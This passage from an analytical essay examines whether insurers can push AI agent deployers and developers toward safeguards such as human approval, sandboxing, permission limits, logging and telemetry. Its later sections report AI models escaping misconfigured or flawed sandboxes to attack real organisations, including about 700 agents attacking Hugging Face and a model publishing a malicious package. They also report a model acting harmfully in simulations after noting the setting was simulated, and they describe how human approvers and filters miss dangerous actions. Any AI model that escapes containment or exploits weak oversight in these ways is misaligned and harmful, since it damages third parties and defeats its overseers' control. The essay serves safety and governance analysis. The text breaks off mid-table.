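The same reasoning applies to the bookkeeping firm, which could save $20,000 by claiming the discount without hiring an approver. It would then have a 4% chance each year of a $1 million loss that the insurer might refuse to cover. If the insurer investigated every such claim, lying would cost the firm an average of $40,000 a year. If it investigated half of them, lying would cost $20,000, the same as having the approver. A firm that cares only about its average costs would therefore be honest if the insurer investigated more than half of these claims, but not if it investigated fewer. A larger discount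 wouldn't change this, because the firm gets the discount whether its answer is true or false.

Such an investigation often seems realistic for large losses. Even a $100,000 audit is only a tenth of a $1 million claim, and good records of who approved each payment would make the audit cheaper. For claims of a few thousand dollars, an audit could cost more than the insurer would save by refusing to pay.

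### When customers demand proof of cover

A discount affects a firm only through the money it saves, but a coverage condition can have a much larger effect if the firm needs insurance to do business. Suppose clients who insist on proof of cover bring the bookkeeping firm $200,000 in profit each year. If every available insurer requires an approval step, the firm can spend $20,000 on it or lose the $200,000, so it will add the step even without a discount.

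Lenders, landlords and business customers often ask for such proof. Trout and colleagues note that financiers won't lease aircraft to airlines without adequate insurance. They also describe how American insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, which was causing new kinds of fires. Its mark of approval became a test of whether a product was insurable, and governments later wrote it into law. Manufacturers that wanted to sell to owners of insured buildings then had good reason to meet the standard, whatever discount those owners received.

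For AI agents, the approval requirement works only if clients ask for insurance that explicitly covers the agent's mistakes. A certificate of insurance typically lists a firm's policies and their limits, but it may not mention every exclusion. A landlord who asks for proof of general liability cover may accept a policy that excludes generative AI, and a client may do the same with a professional liability policy. The firm can then satisfy both without buying explicit AI cover or meeting its conditions.

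Trout and colleagues expect early buyers of AI insurance to tolerate frequent audits because the cover will help them win customers' trust. This is plausible for a start-up selling agents to banks, which may want outside evidence that a product is safe, but less so for a bookkeeping firm whose clients have never asked how it pays their invoices.

A condition can also be wasteful because, unlike a discount, it doesn't let the firm decide whether a safeguard is worth its cost. A firm whose agent pays only small bills might have to spend $20,000 a year on approval to prevent $2,000 of expected harm.

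### When a laxer insurer is available

Conditions are much less effective if another insurer offers coverage without them at a low enough price. In the invoice example, a strict insurer requires approval and charges $16,667, which costs the firm $36,667 in total with the approval step included. A lax insurer that correctly prices the higher risk charges $66,667, so the firm chooses the strict insurer and becomes safer.

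The problem arises when the lax insurer charges too little. At $35,000, its policy costs the firm $1,667 less than the strict insurer's policy plus an approver. The lax insurer's expected claims are $40,000 per policy, so it will lose money in the long run, but it may not notice for a while. If it sells ten of these policies and the losses are independent, it has about a 66% chance of having no claims in the first year. Meanwhile, it wins customers from the strict insurer and does not require them to have an approver.

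Insurers may also underprice deliberately to gain market share. Trout notes that critics of regulation by insurance have documented this practice. The market for agent insurance seems vulnerable to it because the market is small, is expected to grow quickly, and has little claims data that would show when a price is too low.

A strict insurer can also drive firms away by keeping too much of the saving. Suppose it requires approval but charges $50,000, the same 25% discount as before. Including the safeguard, the firm's total cost is $70,000, so it prefers the lax insurer's $66,667 policy, even though that policy is correctly priced. In a competitive market, an insurer that imposes a condition also has to cut its price by at least the cost of the safeguard, unless customers want to see that insurer's policy in particular.

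Nuclear operators have much less room to shop around for insurance. In *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026), an interview by the insurance broker WTW, ANI's Seth Breitmaier says that the pool has insured the vast majority of the commercial nuclear industry for nearly seven decades. Trout's 2024 paper describes ANI as having a monopoly on third-party liability cover, and says that nuclear insurers regularly send specialised engineers to inspect plants. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, plant owners now pay for $500 million of private liability cover. An operator that dislikes an inspector's recommendation can't easily buy that much cover from a more lenient insurer.

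A monopolist can also overcharge or impose pointless conditions, since its customers can't switch to another insurer. Trout suggests regulating its premiums or encouraging companies to insure one another through a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. One such mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, already competes with ANI in some kinds of cover.

Several companies sell AI insurance, so a strict insurer could lose business to laxer rivals. Trout and colleagues suggest that reinsurers, which sell insurance to insurers, could encourage their customers to treat certain safety standards as a minimum requirement. One reinsurer could influence many insurers this way, leaving firms with fewer lax insurers to choose from. But reinsurers also compete with one another, so a single strict reinsurer might lose business too.

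For many firms, the most lenient option is the silent coverage they already have, which makes even a well-priced AI policy look expensive. Exclusions that remove this coverage could therefore make policies with strict conditions easier to sell to firms that notice the change.

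## Whether the pressure reaches the people who design the agent

An insurer's terms bind the company that buys the policy, which often can't change how the agent works. The argument's third premise is that the terms still affect someone who can. Trout notes that scholars increasingly see AI developers, rather than users, as the party that can reduce losses most cheaply, though with various caveats.

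The bookkeeping firm can reduce the risk by having a person approve payments, limiting what the agent may spend in a day, or restricting it to accounts that someone has already checked. A daily limit of $50,000 would have shrunk the $500,000 mistake, though the firm would then have to pay its largest invoices some other way. A list of checked accounts wouldn't have helped if both suppliers the agent confused were on it. Only the developer or the model provider can fix whatever made the agent confuse them.

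### How contracts divide the loss

After repaying its client, the bookkeeping firm can try to recover the money from the developer, and the developer from the provider, but their contracts limit what each can recover. A warranty is a seller's promise about how its product will perform. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, such as a customer's legal costs. A liability cap is the most the seller will pay, and software companies commonly set it at about a year's fees.

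Suppose the firm pays $12,000 a year for its agent and the contract caps the developer's liability at that amount. Even if the agent was badly designed, the firm can recover at most $12,000 of the $500,000 from the developer. After paying a claim, the firm's insurer can usually take over the firm's right to sue the developer, but the cap still applies.

This cap also gives any insurer covering the developer little reason to care how the agent matches suppliers. If the mistake has a 2% chance of happening each year, the agent causes $10,000 of expected harm per customer annually, but the developer's expected liability is at most $240. Raising the contract's cap to $500,000 could increase that liability to $10,000 and give the insurer more reason to want a better design.

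The client never signed the developer's contract, so the cap doesn't bind it. The client could sue the developer directly, but courts are often reluctant to award damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss.

Some contracts shift losses to the provider. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic has disclosed uncapped indemnities, which let the holder pass all of a covered loss to Anthropic. However, AI companies' indemnities have mostly been for copyright claims, so they would probably not help a firm whose agent paid the wrong supplier.

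A bank that spends millions on agents can negotiate for a higher cap or a broader indemnity, and its insurer could make this a condition of cover. Smaller customers usually have to accept the seller's standard terms. For example, Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* take effect when a school agrees to them electronically or starts using the service.

### From the firm's premium to the developer's design

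A deployer's insurance can also influence a developer by changing which agents customers want to buy. Suppose the developer sells its agent to 1,000 bookkeeping firms. For $1 million a year, it could make the agent compare account numbers with past invoices, which would cut each firm's yearly chance of a $500,000 mistake from 2% to 1%. That would prevent $5,000 of expected harm per firm each year, or $5 million in total.

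A firm that pays a flat premium and has a $25,000 deductible saves only $250 a year from the redesign, so it won't pay much for the safer version. If its insurer passes on the full reduction in expected claims to users of that version, the firm saves $5,000. The developer could then charge up to $5,000 extra, and would need at least 200 buyers to recover its costs. Insurers covering a fifth of its customers might therefore be enough to get the agent redesigned. The other 800 firms might get the safer version too, if the developer finds it easier to maintain only one.

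As long as most policies don't mention AI, the developer may not find 200 firms whose insurers distinguish between agents. Those insurers would also have to know that the redesign halves the risk. It would help if insurers shared the work of testing. Trout says that car insurers jointly fund a research institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes, which no individual driver could afford to do. But he says insurers don't usually cooperate this way.

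An insurer has more direct influence when the developer is the policyholder. According to Trout, AI developers practically need general liability and cyber policies to sell to large businesses. This requirement won't change an agent's design much unless customers start asking for explicit coverage. If they do, insurance can also reassure them, because an insurer loses money if it covers an unsafe product cheaply, which makes its judgment more credible than the developer's advertising.

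Start-ups seem to be the developers that insurers can influence most easily. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) notes that insurance lets firms too small to absorb their own losses make uncertain AI investments. These firms have good reason to accept an insurer's conditions.

The model provider is harder to influence through insurance. A developer's insurer could charge less for agents built on a more reliable model, and some developers would switch. But the provider sells the same model for thousands of other purposes, and invoice-paying agents may bring in too little of its revenue to affect how it trains its next model.

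### Customers, strangers and the size of the accident

Trout argues that the value of insurance depends on the kind of accident. He separates accidents that harm a company's customers from those that harm third parties, and small, frequent losses from rare ones above $100 million. The examples of large accidents below are his, while the examples of small accidents apply his categories to everyday agents.

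| | The victim is a customer | The victim is a third party |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A bookkeeping agent pays the same bill twice | A marketing agent puts a photographer's work in an advertisement without permission |
| Large and rare | A coding agent adds a bug to a major technology platform, causing widespread shutdowns | A model in testing copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes |

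The July break-in at Hugging Face resembles the last of these, though probably with much smaller losses. The $500,000 mistake is well below $100 million, and it harms a client of the bookkeeping firm. The firm, which is the developer's customer, also suffers because it has to repay the client.

Trout expects insurance to add least when the victims are customers, because customers can already pay less for a bad product or stop buying it. A firm that knows the redesigned agent would save it $5,000 a year will pay up to that much more for it, so the developer has reason to improve the agent even without insurance or the threat of a lawsuit. Trout reviewed the evidence and found that increased liability sometimes has little or no effect on product safety. Moral hazard also matters less in this case, because an insured developer would still lose customers if its agent got worse.

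This reasoning works only if customers can tell which products are safe. Trout reports that in economic models, the less customers can tell about a product's safety, the further the seller's precautions tend to fall below the ideal level. Competition can make this worse when safety research has a large fixed cost, because each company spreads that cost over fewer sales. When products are close substitutes, though, companies may compete on safety and even spend too much on it.

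A bookkeeping firm will soon notice an agent that pays bills twice, but it can't easily notice a 2% yearly chance of a $500,000 mistake. The firm has a 90% chance of going five years without such a mistake, compared with 95% if it buys the redesigned agent, so it would learn almost nothing from five accident-free years about which version is safer. An insurer with several thousand policyholders could find out much sooner. Trout allows for this by saying that insurers can help companies prove their products are safe, but the insurer's advantage suggests that insurance could do more for everyday agents than his overall conclusion implies.

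Third parties have no such influence over sales. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI that it could cancel, and a photographer whose work ends up in an advertisement can't switch to another marketing agent. When third parties are harmed, liability is one of the few things that make the developer pay, which gives its insurer more influence over it. But the most serious of these accidents are likely to involve the largest AI companies, which depend on insurers the least.

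### What the largest labs do

Insurance Journal (2025), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. One person familiar with the matter said the figure was much lower, but everyone agreed that the cover fell far short of the potential losses from lawsuits. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, OpenAI was considering self-insurance, which means setting aside its own money for claims. It had raised about $60 billion from investors, or 200 times its reported cover.

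Sellers reports that Anthropic's insurance didn't cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, so the company had to pay part of it itself. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that, according to the filing, even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident.

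An insurance premium would be tiny for a company the size of Anthropic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has $131 billion on hand and had $16.8 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If it bought $300 million of cover for $30 million a year, the premium would equal about four hours of revenue, and a 25% discount would save it about one hour of revenue.

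To save money, a company would still adopt a $5 million safeguard that earned it a $7.5 million discount. But a lab's most important safety decisions can cost far more. According to the filing, Anthropic may delay or withhold a model that needs more testing, which could hurt its competitive position. If a one-week delay lost the company 1% of that week's revenue, it would cost nearly $13 million, and no realistic discount on a $30 million premium would cover many such delays.

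A lab that insures itself still has reason to be careful, because it bears its own losses. Trout finds little evidence that the major developers are too poor to pay for the harm they might cause. He estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial cover, which is less than a sixth of Anthropic's cash. His case for insuring labs depends on them misjudging or neglecting the risk. For example, managers often stay in their jobs for only a few years, so a disaster that may never happen matters less to them than this year's results. A premium makes the lab pay for part of that risk now.

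However, an outside insurer may not know enough to correct a lab's judgment. *Investigating an insurance for AI startup*, a business proposal on the forum LessWrong, rules out the biggest labs as customers because they mostly don't need external insurance and understand the risk much better than insurers do. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, AIUC founder Dattani (2026) suggests a mutual insurer for the labs that would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Each lab would then lose money when its rivals had accidents, and its engineers would know what to look for. But the labs would have to agree to join and to let competitors examine their mistakes.

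### California's suit against OpenAI

Courts have not settled when an AI company is liable for what its agents do. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges about 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days. The complaint accuses OpenAI of ignoring warning signs, monitoring its experiments poorly and misleading the public about safety. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

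California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, which means interference with rights that a community shares. It is asking the court to make the defendants stop the alleged practices, repay improperly obtained money and any profits from the practices, and each pay $2,500 for every violation of the competition law. Those penalties would total $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, and $5 billion if it counted a million misled users the same way.

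OpenAI's insurers probably won't pay these penalties in either case. Section 533.5 of California's Insurance Code bars insurers from covering fines, penalties or restitution when the attorney general sues under the Unfair Competition Law. The suit could therefore make OpenAI more careful without giving its insurers any new reason to demand safeguards.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI could still affect insurance indirectly. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Whether a company could have foreseen the harm is usually central to a negligence claim, so if a court agreed with California, victims of similar attacks might more easily win damages that insurers would have to pay.

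Florida's case is closer to the claims that victims might bring. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state is seeking damages for negligence and under strict liability, which can make a company pay even if it was careful. The case concerns ChatGPT rather than agents, but a ruling that strict liability applies to an AI model could also matter for agents.

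Insurers have no reason to charge for harm that nobody is liable for. But until courts decide such cases, liability is uncertain, and an insurer can lose money even on a claim that fails, because liability policies usually pay for the policyholder's lawyers.

Supporters can reply that clearer liability would give insurers more influence. Trout cites an estimate that liability insurers make 90% of all payments to people who win or settle injury and damage claims, so new liability would fall largely on insurers. He adds that if insurers prove good at preventing some kind of harm, lawmakers have a reason to make developers liable for it.

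Clearer liability would probably give insurers the most influence over smaller developers, which need to buy cover. A lab that pays its own claims would be affected directly rather than through an insurer. A ruling in favour of third parties would not change the $12,000 cap in the bookkeeping firm's contract, so the developer would still have little to lose from a payment to the wrong supplier.

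## Which agent safeguards an insurer can see and verify

To reward or require a safeguard, an insurer has to know whether the firm has it, whether it stays on throughout the policy year, and whether it works. The argument's fourth premise is that insurers can find this out.

The bookkeeping firm's approval step holds the agent's payments above $50,000 until a person approves them. A screenshot of the software's settings can prove that the step existed that day. The insurer needs records covering the whole year to know that nobody raised the threshold or let the agent skip the step. To know that the step works, the insurer usually needs to test whether the approver would notice a payment going to the wrong supplier, because many years may pass before the agent makes that mistake.

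The costs in this table are rough comparisons, and they assume that the firm cooperates.

| Safeguard | What an insurer can inspect | Cost of checking | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Thresholds, records of who approved what and how quickly, results of planted errors | Low for records, moderate for planted errors | How carefully people read ordinary requests |
| Sandboxing | Settings, and an attempt to connect to the outside from within | Low for an automatic connection test, high for expert testing | Flaws that nobody has discovered |
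| Permission limits | The agent's access rights and its spending limit at the bank | Low | Harm the agent can do within its limits |
| Logging | Sample records, how long the firm keeps them and who can edit them | Low to moderate | Actions that the log never captured |
| Input and output filters | Whether they are on, how often they block something, how many test cases they miss | Moderate | How many real cases they miss |
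| Rollback | Backups and a trial restoration | Moderate | Effects outside the firm's systems |
| The model's trained behaviour | The provider's test results, trials on sample tasks | High | Behaviour in situations that nobody tested |

### How carefully people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

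These testers had nothing at stake, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing human approval with an automatic check. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found more caution in a study of 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated agent through a day of errands. The 34 who had to approve every action allowed 40% of those that went beyond the assigned task, or about 32% excluding a harmless-looking call to the airport to confirm a flight. They spent an average of eight seconds on each request, barely enough time to compare an account number with last month's invoice.

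A payment to a supplier with a similar name is especially hard to catch because nothing looks wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people oversee a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily noticed faults that made a check fail, but they often missed faults that passed the checks, while remaining highly confident in their judgment. An insurer therefore can't learn much by asking approvers how careful they are.

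An insurer could instead ask for the override rate, the share of requests that reviewers reject or correct, as Trout and colleagues suggest. But it would learn little from this rate about whether reviewers catch rare mistakes. If the risk of a mistaken $500,000 payment is 2% a year, even a perfect reviewer would stop one only about once in fifty years. In the other years, a reviewer who approved everything unread would have the same record on payments of this size.

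Changes in the override rate may be more informative. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes tracking how acceptance rates shift as reviewers tire. If an approver queries one in fifty payments each morning but none of the similar payments in the late afternoon, the approver has probably stopped reading. The paper also recommends that reviewers not benefit from approving the agent's work or have targets that discourage scrutiny. An insurer can check both fairly easily by asking about the reviewer's job and pay.

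Approval records also miss some kinds of supervision. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. Some of these users may be supervising well even though they approve almost nothing by hand.

Planted test cases measure effectiveness more directly. An evaluator puts a payment with the wrong account number into the approver's queue, and the software blocks the payment even if the approver accepts it. In the bookkeeping example, approval cuts the yearly risk from 2% to 0.5% only if the approver catches three-quarters of the mistakes, or about 15 of 20 planted errors. An approver as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would catch about three of the 20 and reduce the yearly risk only to about 1.7%.

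Twenty cases are enough to tell these two people apart, but not to distinguish approvers whose catch rates are closer together. A score of 15 out of 20 is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 51% to 91%. Approvers who know they may be tested could also read more carefully than usual, which would raise their scores. If the tests continued unannounced all year, the extra care would also make the approval step more effective.

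Many companies try to improve human approval by asking for it less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a reviewer who gets five requests will read them all, but one who gets hundreds is likely to approve the three-hundredth without reading it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued for sending people only the higher-impact or uncertain actions. The bookkeeping firm's $50,000 threshold does this.

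Yan's results suggest that people who receive fewer approval requests don't necessarily review them more carefully. One group set rules in advance and received about 11 requests instead of 18, yet approved 67% of the overreaching actions that reached them, compared with 40% in the group that saw every request. The comparison is imperfect because the first group's own rules determined which requests they saw. Still, an insurer that gives credit for fewer requests should also test how well the reviewer catches overreaching actions.

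The amount of human review an agent needs is also hard to judge from its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's.

An insurer might do better to accept an automatic reviewer that it can test repeatedly. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the testers, and its performance didn't decline during long sessions. Requiring a person to approve each action could therefore improve safety less than requiring a minimum catch rate. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes.

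### A sandbox with an open connection

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside company had built the test environments. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed.

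Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor its partner knew the test sandbox had an open internet connection. If an insurer had asked whether the sandbox blocked internet access, its main protection, both companies could honestly have said yes. Reading the prompts would not have exposed the error, because they contained the same false statement.

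The earliest incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, more than half a policy year later. Anthropic had started looking only in July, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the intrusions themselves.

Someone could easily have found this fault by trying to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before each test. Anthropic says that checking connections beforehand and monitoring logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it says it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration itself. It now asks partners to verify isolation before every evaluation and monitor tests as they run. An insurer could require the same checks and ask for a record of each result.

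A connection test would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. The sandbox was on, but OpenAI's agents got out through a software flaw that nobody had known about. Finding such a flaw takes skilled testers, and even they can't show that none remains.

Ordinary businesses are more likely to have a sandbox that is switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six major coding agents. Three had a sandbox that users had to switch on, two had one on by default but let users rerun a failed command outside it, and one had none. An insurer that asks only whether the product includes a sandbox would therefore learn little about how the customer uses it.

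A sandbox can also work perfectly without reducing the main risk. The bookkeeping agent needs access to the bank to do its job, so keeping it away from everything else won't stop it from paying the wrong supplier.

### Limits, filters, rollback and training

Permission limits are easiest to verify when someone other than the agent's developer enforces them. The firm's bank can confirm that the agent's account can't send more than $50,000 a day. Limits that depend on an AI system to interpret the agent's actions are less certain. Yan tested a system that sorted an agent's tools into categories, such as spending or deleting, so that users could ban a whole category. It failed to stop 14% of the tools in a banned category.

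Trout and colleagues suggest asking whether the person responsible for AI risk knows the "rule of two". Under this rule, an agent may have at most two of three powers: reading material from untrusted sources, seeing private data, and communicating externally or making important changes. An insurer can check whether an agent follows the rule from a list of its permissions. But the bookkeeping agent has all three powers, since it reads suppliers' invoices, sees clients' accounts and sends money. Removing one would make it much less useful, so the insurer would have to rely on other safeguards as well.

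Input and output filters automatically block dangerous material or actions. An insurer can test them, but the results depend heavily on the cases it uses. Anthropic's automatic check missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the testers' experiment. After improvements, it missed 7% of the artificial attacks written with Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. An insurer that sees only one of these figures could easily misjudge the filter, particularly if it doesn't know which version the customer uses.

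Rollback means restoring a system to its state before an agent's mistake. The insurer can ask for a trial restoration, which is better evidence than a statement that backups exist. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or exposed files, or could have. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was unrecoverable and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. People are probably more likely to report serious losses, so the true shares may be lower. Rollback also can't undo effects outside the restored system, so restoring the bookkeeping firm's ledger would not recover the $500,000.

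The trained behaviour of the model is the hardest safeguard to verify. Anthropic says its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as serious as that in the September account, even though it had far more access to the models than an insurer would. In a simulation it later built of a misconfigured test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. But in a related simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about using these results to predict real-world behaviour.

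Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, instead propose training simple detectors on a model's internal activity to measure how rigid its preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues goals. Insurers could then charge more for models that score higher. The detectors might reveal tendencies that a model's outputs don't, but Boddy and Joseph haven't yet tested the proposal. It also requires access to that internal activity, which the bookkeeping firm's insurer is unlikely to get from a provider.

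### What logs make possible

A log can help prevent harm if a person or program watches it live and can stop the agent. Otherwise, it mainly helps people find out what went wrong, as it did for Anthropic. The company eventually searched about 481 million stored transcripts, using software to pick out 9.2 million for closer review. These records let it identify and notify the victims, but only after the break-ins had happened. Its first search had missed one incident.

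Logs matter to an insurer mostly because they make other policy terms enforceable. For example, a policy may have a lower limit for mistaken payments that nobody approved. If the firm can't show whether anyone approved a payment, the two sides may argue over which limit applies. The policy could settle this in advance by putting the burden of proof on the firm, which would then have a strong reason to keep good records.

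Exclusions raise the same problem. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers exclude losses from failures in the underlying model, since one faulty model could cause claims from many customers. They admit that without proper logs, investigators often can't tell a model's error from a mistake in setting up the agent. In the bookkeeping case, the model may have confused two names, or the developer's software may have given it an outdated supplier list. To tell which happened, an investigator would need to know which model version ran, what information it received and what it did next.

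In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose that insurers assess risk from these records instead of from the product's name. They argue that this works only when an agent has a defined role with limited permissions. A thousand records from agents that only pay invoices are much easier to compare than a thousand from agents that might do anything. Limiting an agent's permissions therefore makes its history more useful to an insurer, as well as limiting the damage it can do.

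Even comparable logs may predict accidents poorly. Xu and colleagues scored 5,000 coding runs by features such as how irreversible each action was. Using the score to pick the risky run from a pair of one risky and one safe run would work about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A more complex method reached 68%, but its results would be harder to explain to a customer.

### From questionnaires to live data

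Questionnaires are the cheapest way to check safeguards, and cyber insurers have long relied on them. They work best for simple facts, such as whether the agent can send money. But firms often answer incorrectly, by mistake or on purpose. Even a well-informed company can be wrong about its own systems, as Anthropic's sandbox shows.

An independent auditor can examine the settings and a sample of the records to establish that the approval step exists and was on during the sampled period. An audit costs much more than a form, and Trout and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of hands-on underwriting would be too expensive for many customers.

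Testing provides better evidence that a safeguard works. Trout and colleagues distinguish performance evaluations, which measure how an agent behaves under expected conditions, from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make it fail. A performance evaluation could test for the supplier mix-up, perhaps with 1,000 invoices from suppliers with similar names. If the agent made no mistakes, its true error rate on such invoices could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, a firm that pays 5,000 of them a year could expect about 15 mistakes. Showing that an agent is safe enough therefore takes very large samples, although testing can quickly reveal a bad one.

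None of these checks shows what happens between visits. To cover those periods, Trout and colleagues want insurers to get continuous usage data, or telemetry, from cloud companies and model providers. It could include which model version a customer runs, whether the provider's filters are on, how often the agent takes high-impact actions and whether human approval steps are triggering as intended. Car insurers already collect driving data in a similar way, and some cyber insurers get security data from cloud companies. For AI agents, telemetry for insurers is mostly a proposal, and Trout and colleagues expect frequent audits to come first.

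The obvious objection is privacy, since the bookkeeping agent's records show whom each client pays and how much, and those clients never agreed to share this with an insurer. Developers worry that a careless insurer could let competitors see their system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. A developer may have spent months refining these prompts, and the data that Trout and colleagues list include how a customer structures them. Policyholders may also fear that an insurer will use the data to raise their premiums or contest their claims.

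Summaries can address part of this. A summary could show, without names, that the agent made 212 payments above $50,000 last month and that a person approved 209 of them. The insurer could ask for details of the other three immediately or only after a claim. Trout and colleagues likewise suggest anonymous, aggregate data about what models produce. But the insurer would have to trust whoever calculates the summary, so it would still need occasional audits of the underlying records.

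Model providers also see only part of what happens. A provider can record that its model requested a payment, but the approval may happen in the developer's software or by email. The provider also has a stake in the outcome, because if its model caused the loss, the insurer could use the provider's data to seek the money from it. Insurers would probably need records from both the developer and the provider, and small firms have little power to make either cooperate.

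### Why a yearly check ages quickly

Insurers usually set terms once a year, but an agent can change many times before the policy ends. The developer may switch models, add a tool or change a default setting, and employees may give the agent broader permissions to avoid interruptions. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions with its coding agent in June 2026 started in a mode that skips permission checks.

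An AI vendor can change a safeguard without the customer doing anything. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making the automatic check the default for new sessions on several of its plans. If a firm had truthfully told its insurer in January that a person approved the coding agent's commands, that could have become false in August even though the firm hadn't changed any settings. By Anthropic's measurements, the change made users safer, but the insurer would still have been covering a different system from the one it had assessed.

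A hypothetical example shows why frequent checks matter. Suppose an update or a hurried employee has a 10% chance each month of switching off the approval step, which then stays off unnoticed until the next check. After a year without checks, the chance that the step is still on is 28%. With checks every three months, it never falls below about 73%.

Trout and colleagues recommend repeating technical tests about every quarter but re-auditing the full set of technical and organisational safeguards only once a year. Insurers could then catch a worse model fairly quickly, but might not notice until the next annual audit that a human approver had stopped reading the requests. Trout and colleagues also report that the length of tasks agents can complete without help doubles about every four months, which would mean an eightfold increase over a policy year. Firms may give agents larger jobs as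 a result, and an approval step designed for single payments may not suit an agent that runs the whole accounts department.

Insurers can reduce this problem without waiting for live data by requiring firms to report a new model or broader permissions, and to rerun a small set of tests after each change. They can also ask firms to lock important settings, which Anthropic lets administrators do for a whole organisation. These conditions work best when the firm controls its agent. The bookkeeping firm may not know when its developer changes models, so its insurer would need the developer to report the change.

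## How an insurer can turn a safeguard into a price

Suppose the insurer has confirmed that the bookkeeping firm's approval step stays on and catches mistakes. The insurer still has to decide how much the step should lower the premium. The argument's fifth premise is that insurers can tell what each safeguard is worth and have reason to set premiums accordingly.

### Why past claims are a poor guide

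Insurers usually set prices from past claims. They work out what share of policyholders make a claim in a year, multiply it by the average cost of a claim, and add something for expenses and profit. To price a safeguard, they compare policyholders who had it with similar ones who didn't.

When losses are rare, an insurer needs many policyholders to tell whether a safeguard reduces them. If an approval step cuts the yearly chance of a $500,000 mistake from 2% to 0.5%, the insurer would have to follow about 860 firms with the step and 860 without it for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the step only cuts the chance to 1.5%, the insurer would need about 10,800 firms in each group.

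Nobody has records like that for AI agents. Xu and colleagues write that systematic claim histories don't exist yet. Trout and colleagues add that many AI lawsuits settle out of court or take years, and that public databases rarely if ever record what an incident cost. An agent can also keep producing plausible wrong answers without anyone noticing. Companies that do notice may not disclose it publicly, which is one of California's allegations against OpenAI.

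Old claims data can also mislead because the technology changes fast. In an analysis that Trout and colleagues include, AIUC estimated that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while usage grew about 4.5 times a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the period. The data are noisy and cover only a short period, but if the estimate is right, an insurer still using the 2023 rate in 2025 would have expected about five times as many incidents as actually occurred. The worst incidents became more expensive over the same years, so the insurer could also have charged too little to cover those.

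### A formula that starts from tests

Trout and colleagues propose a formula that doesn't need a long claims history:

$$\text{premium} = \frac{\text{severity} \times \text{probability} \times \text{usage} \times \text{system features} \times \text{sector} \times \text{accumulation}}{1 - \text{profit margin}}$$

The first three terms give the expected loss, and the next three adjust it up or down. The table applies the formula to the bookkeeping firm with invented figures and ignores the deductible. The formula has no term for expenses, so the example includes them in the profit margin.

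| Factor | Bookkeeping example | Where the number would come from |
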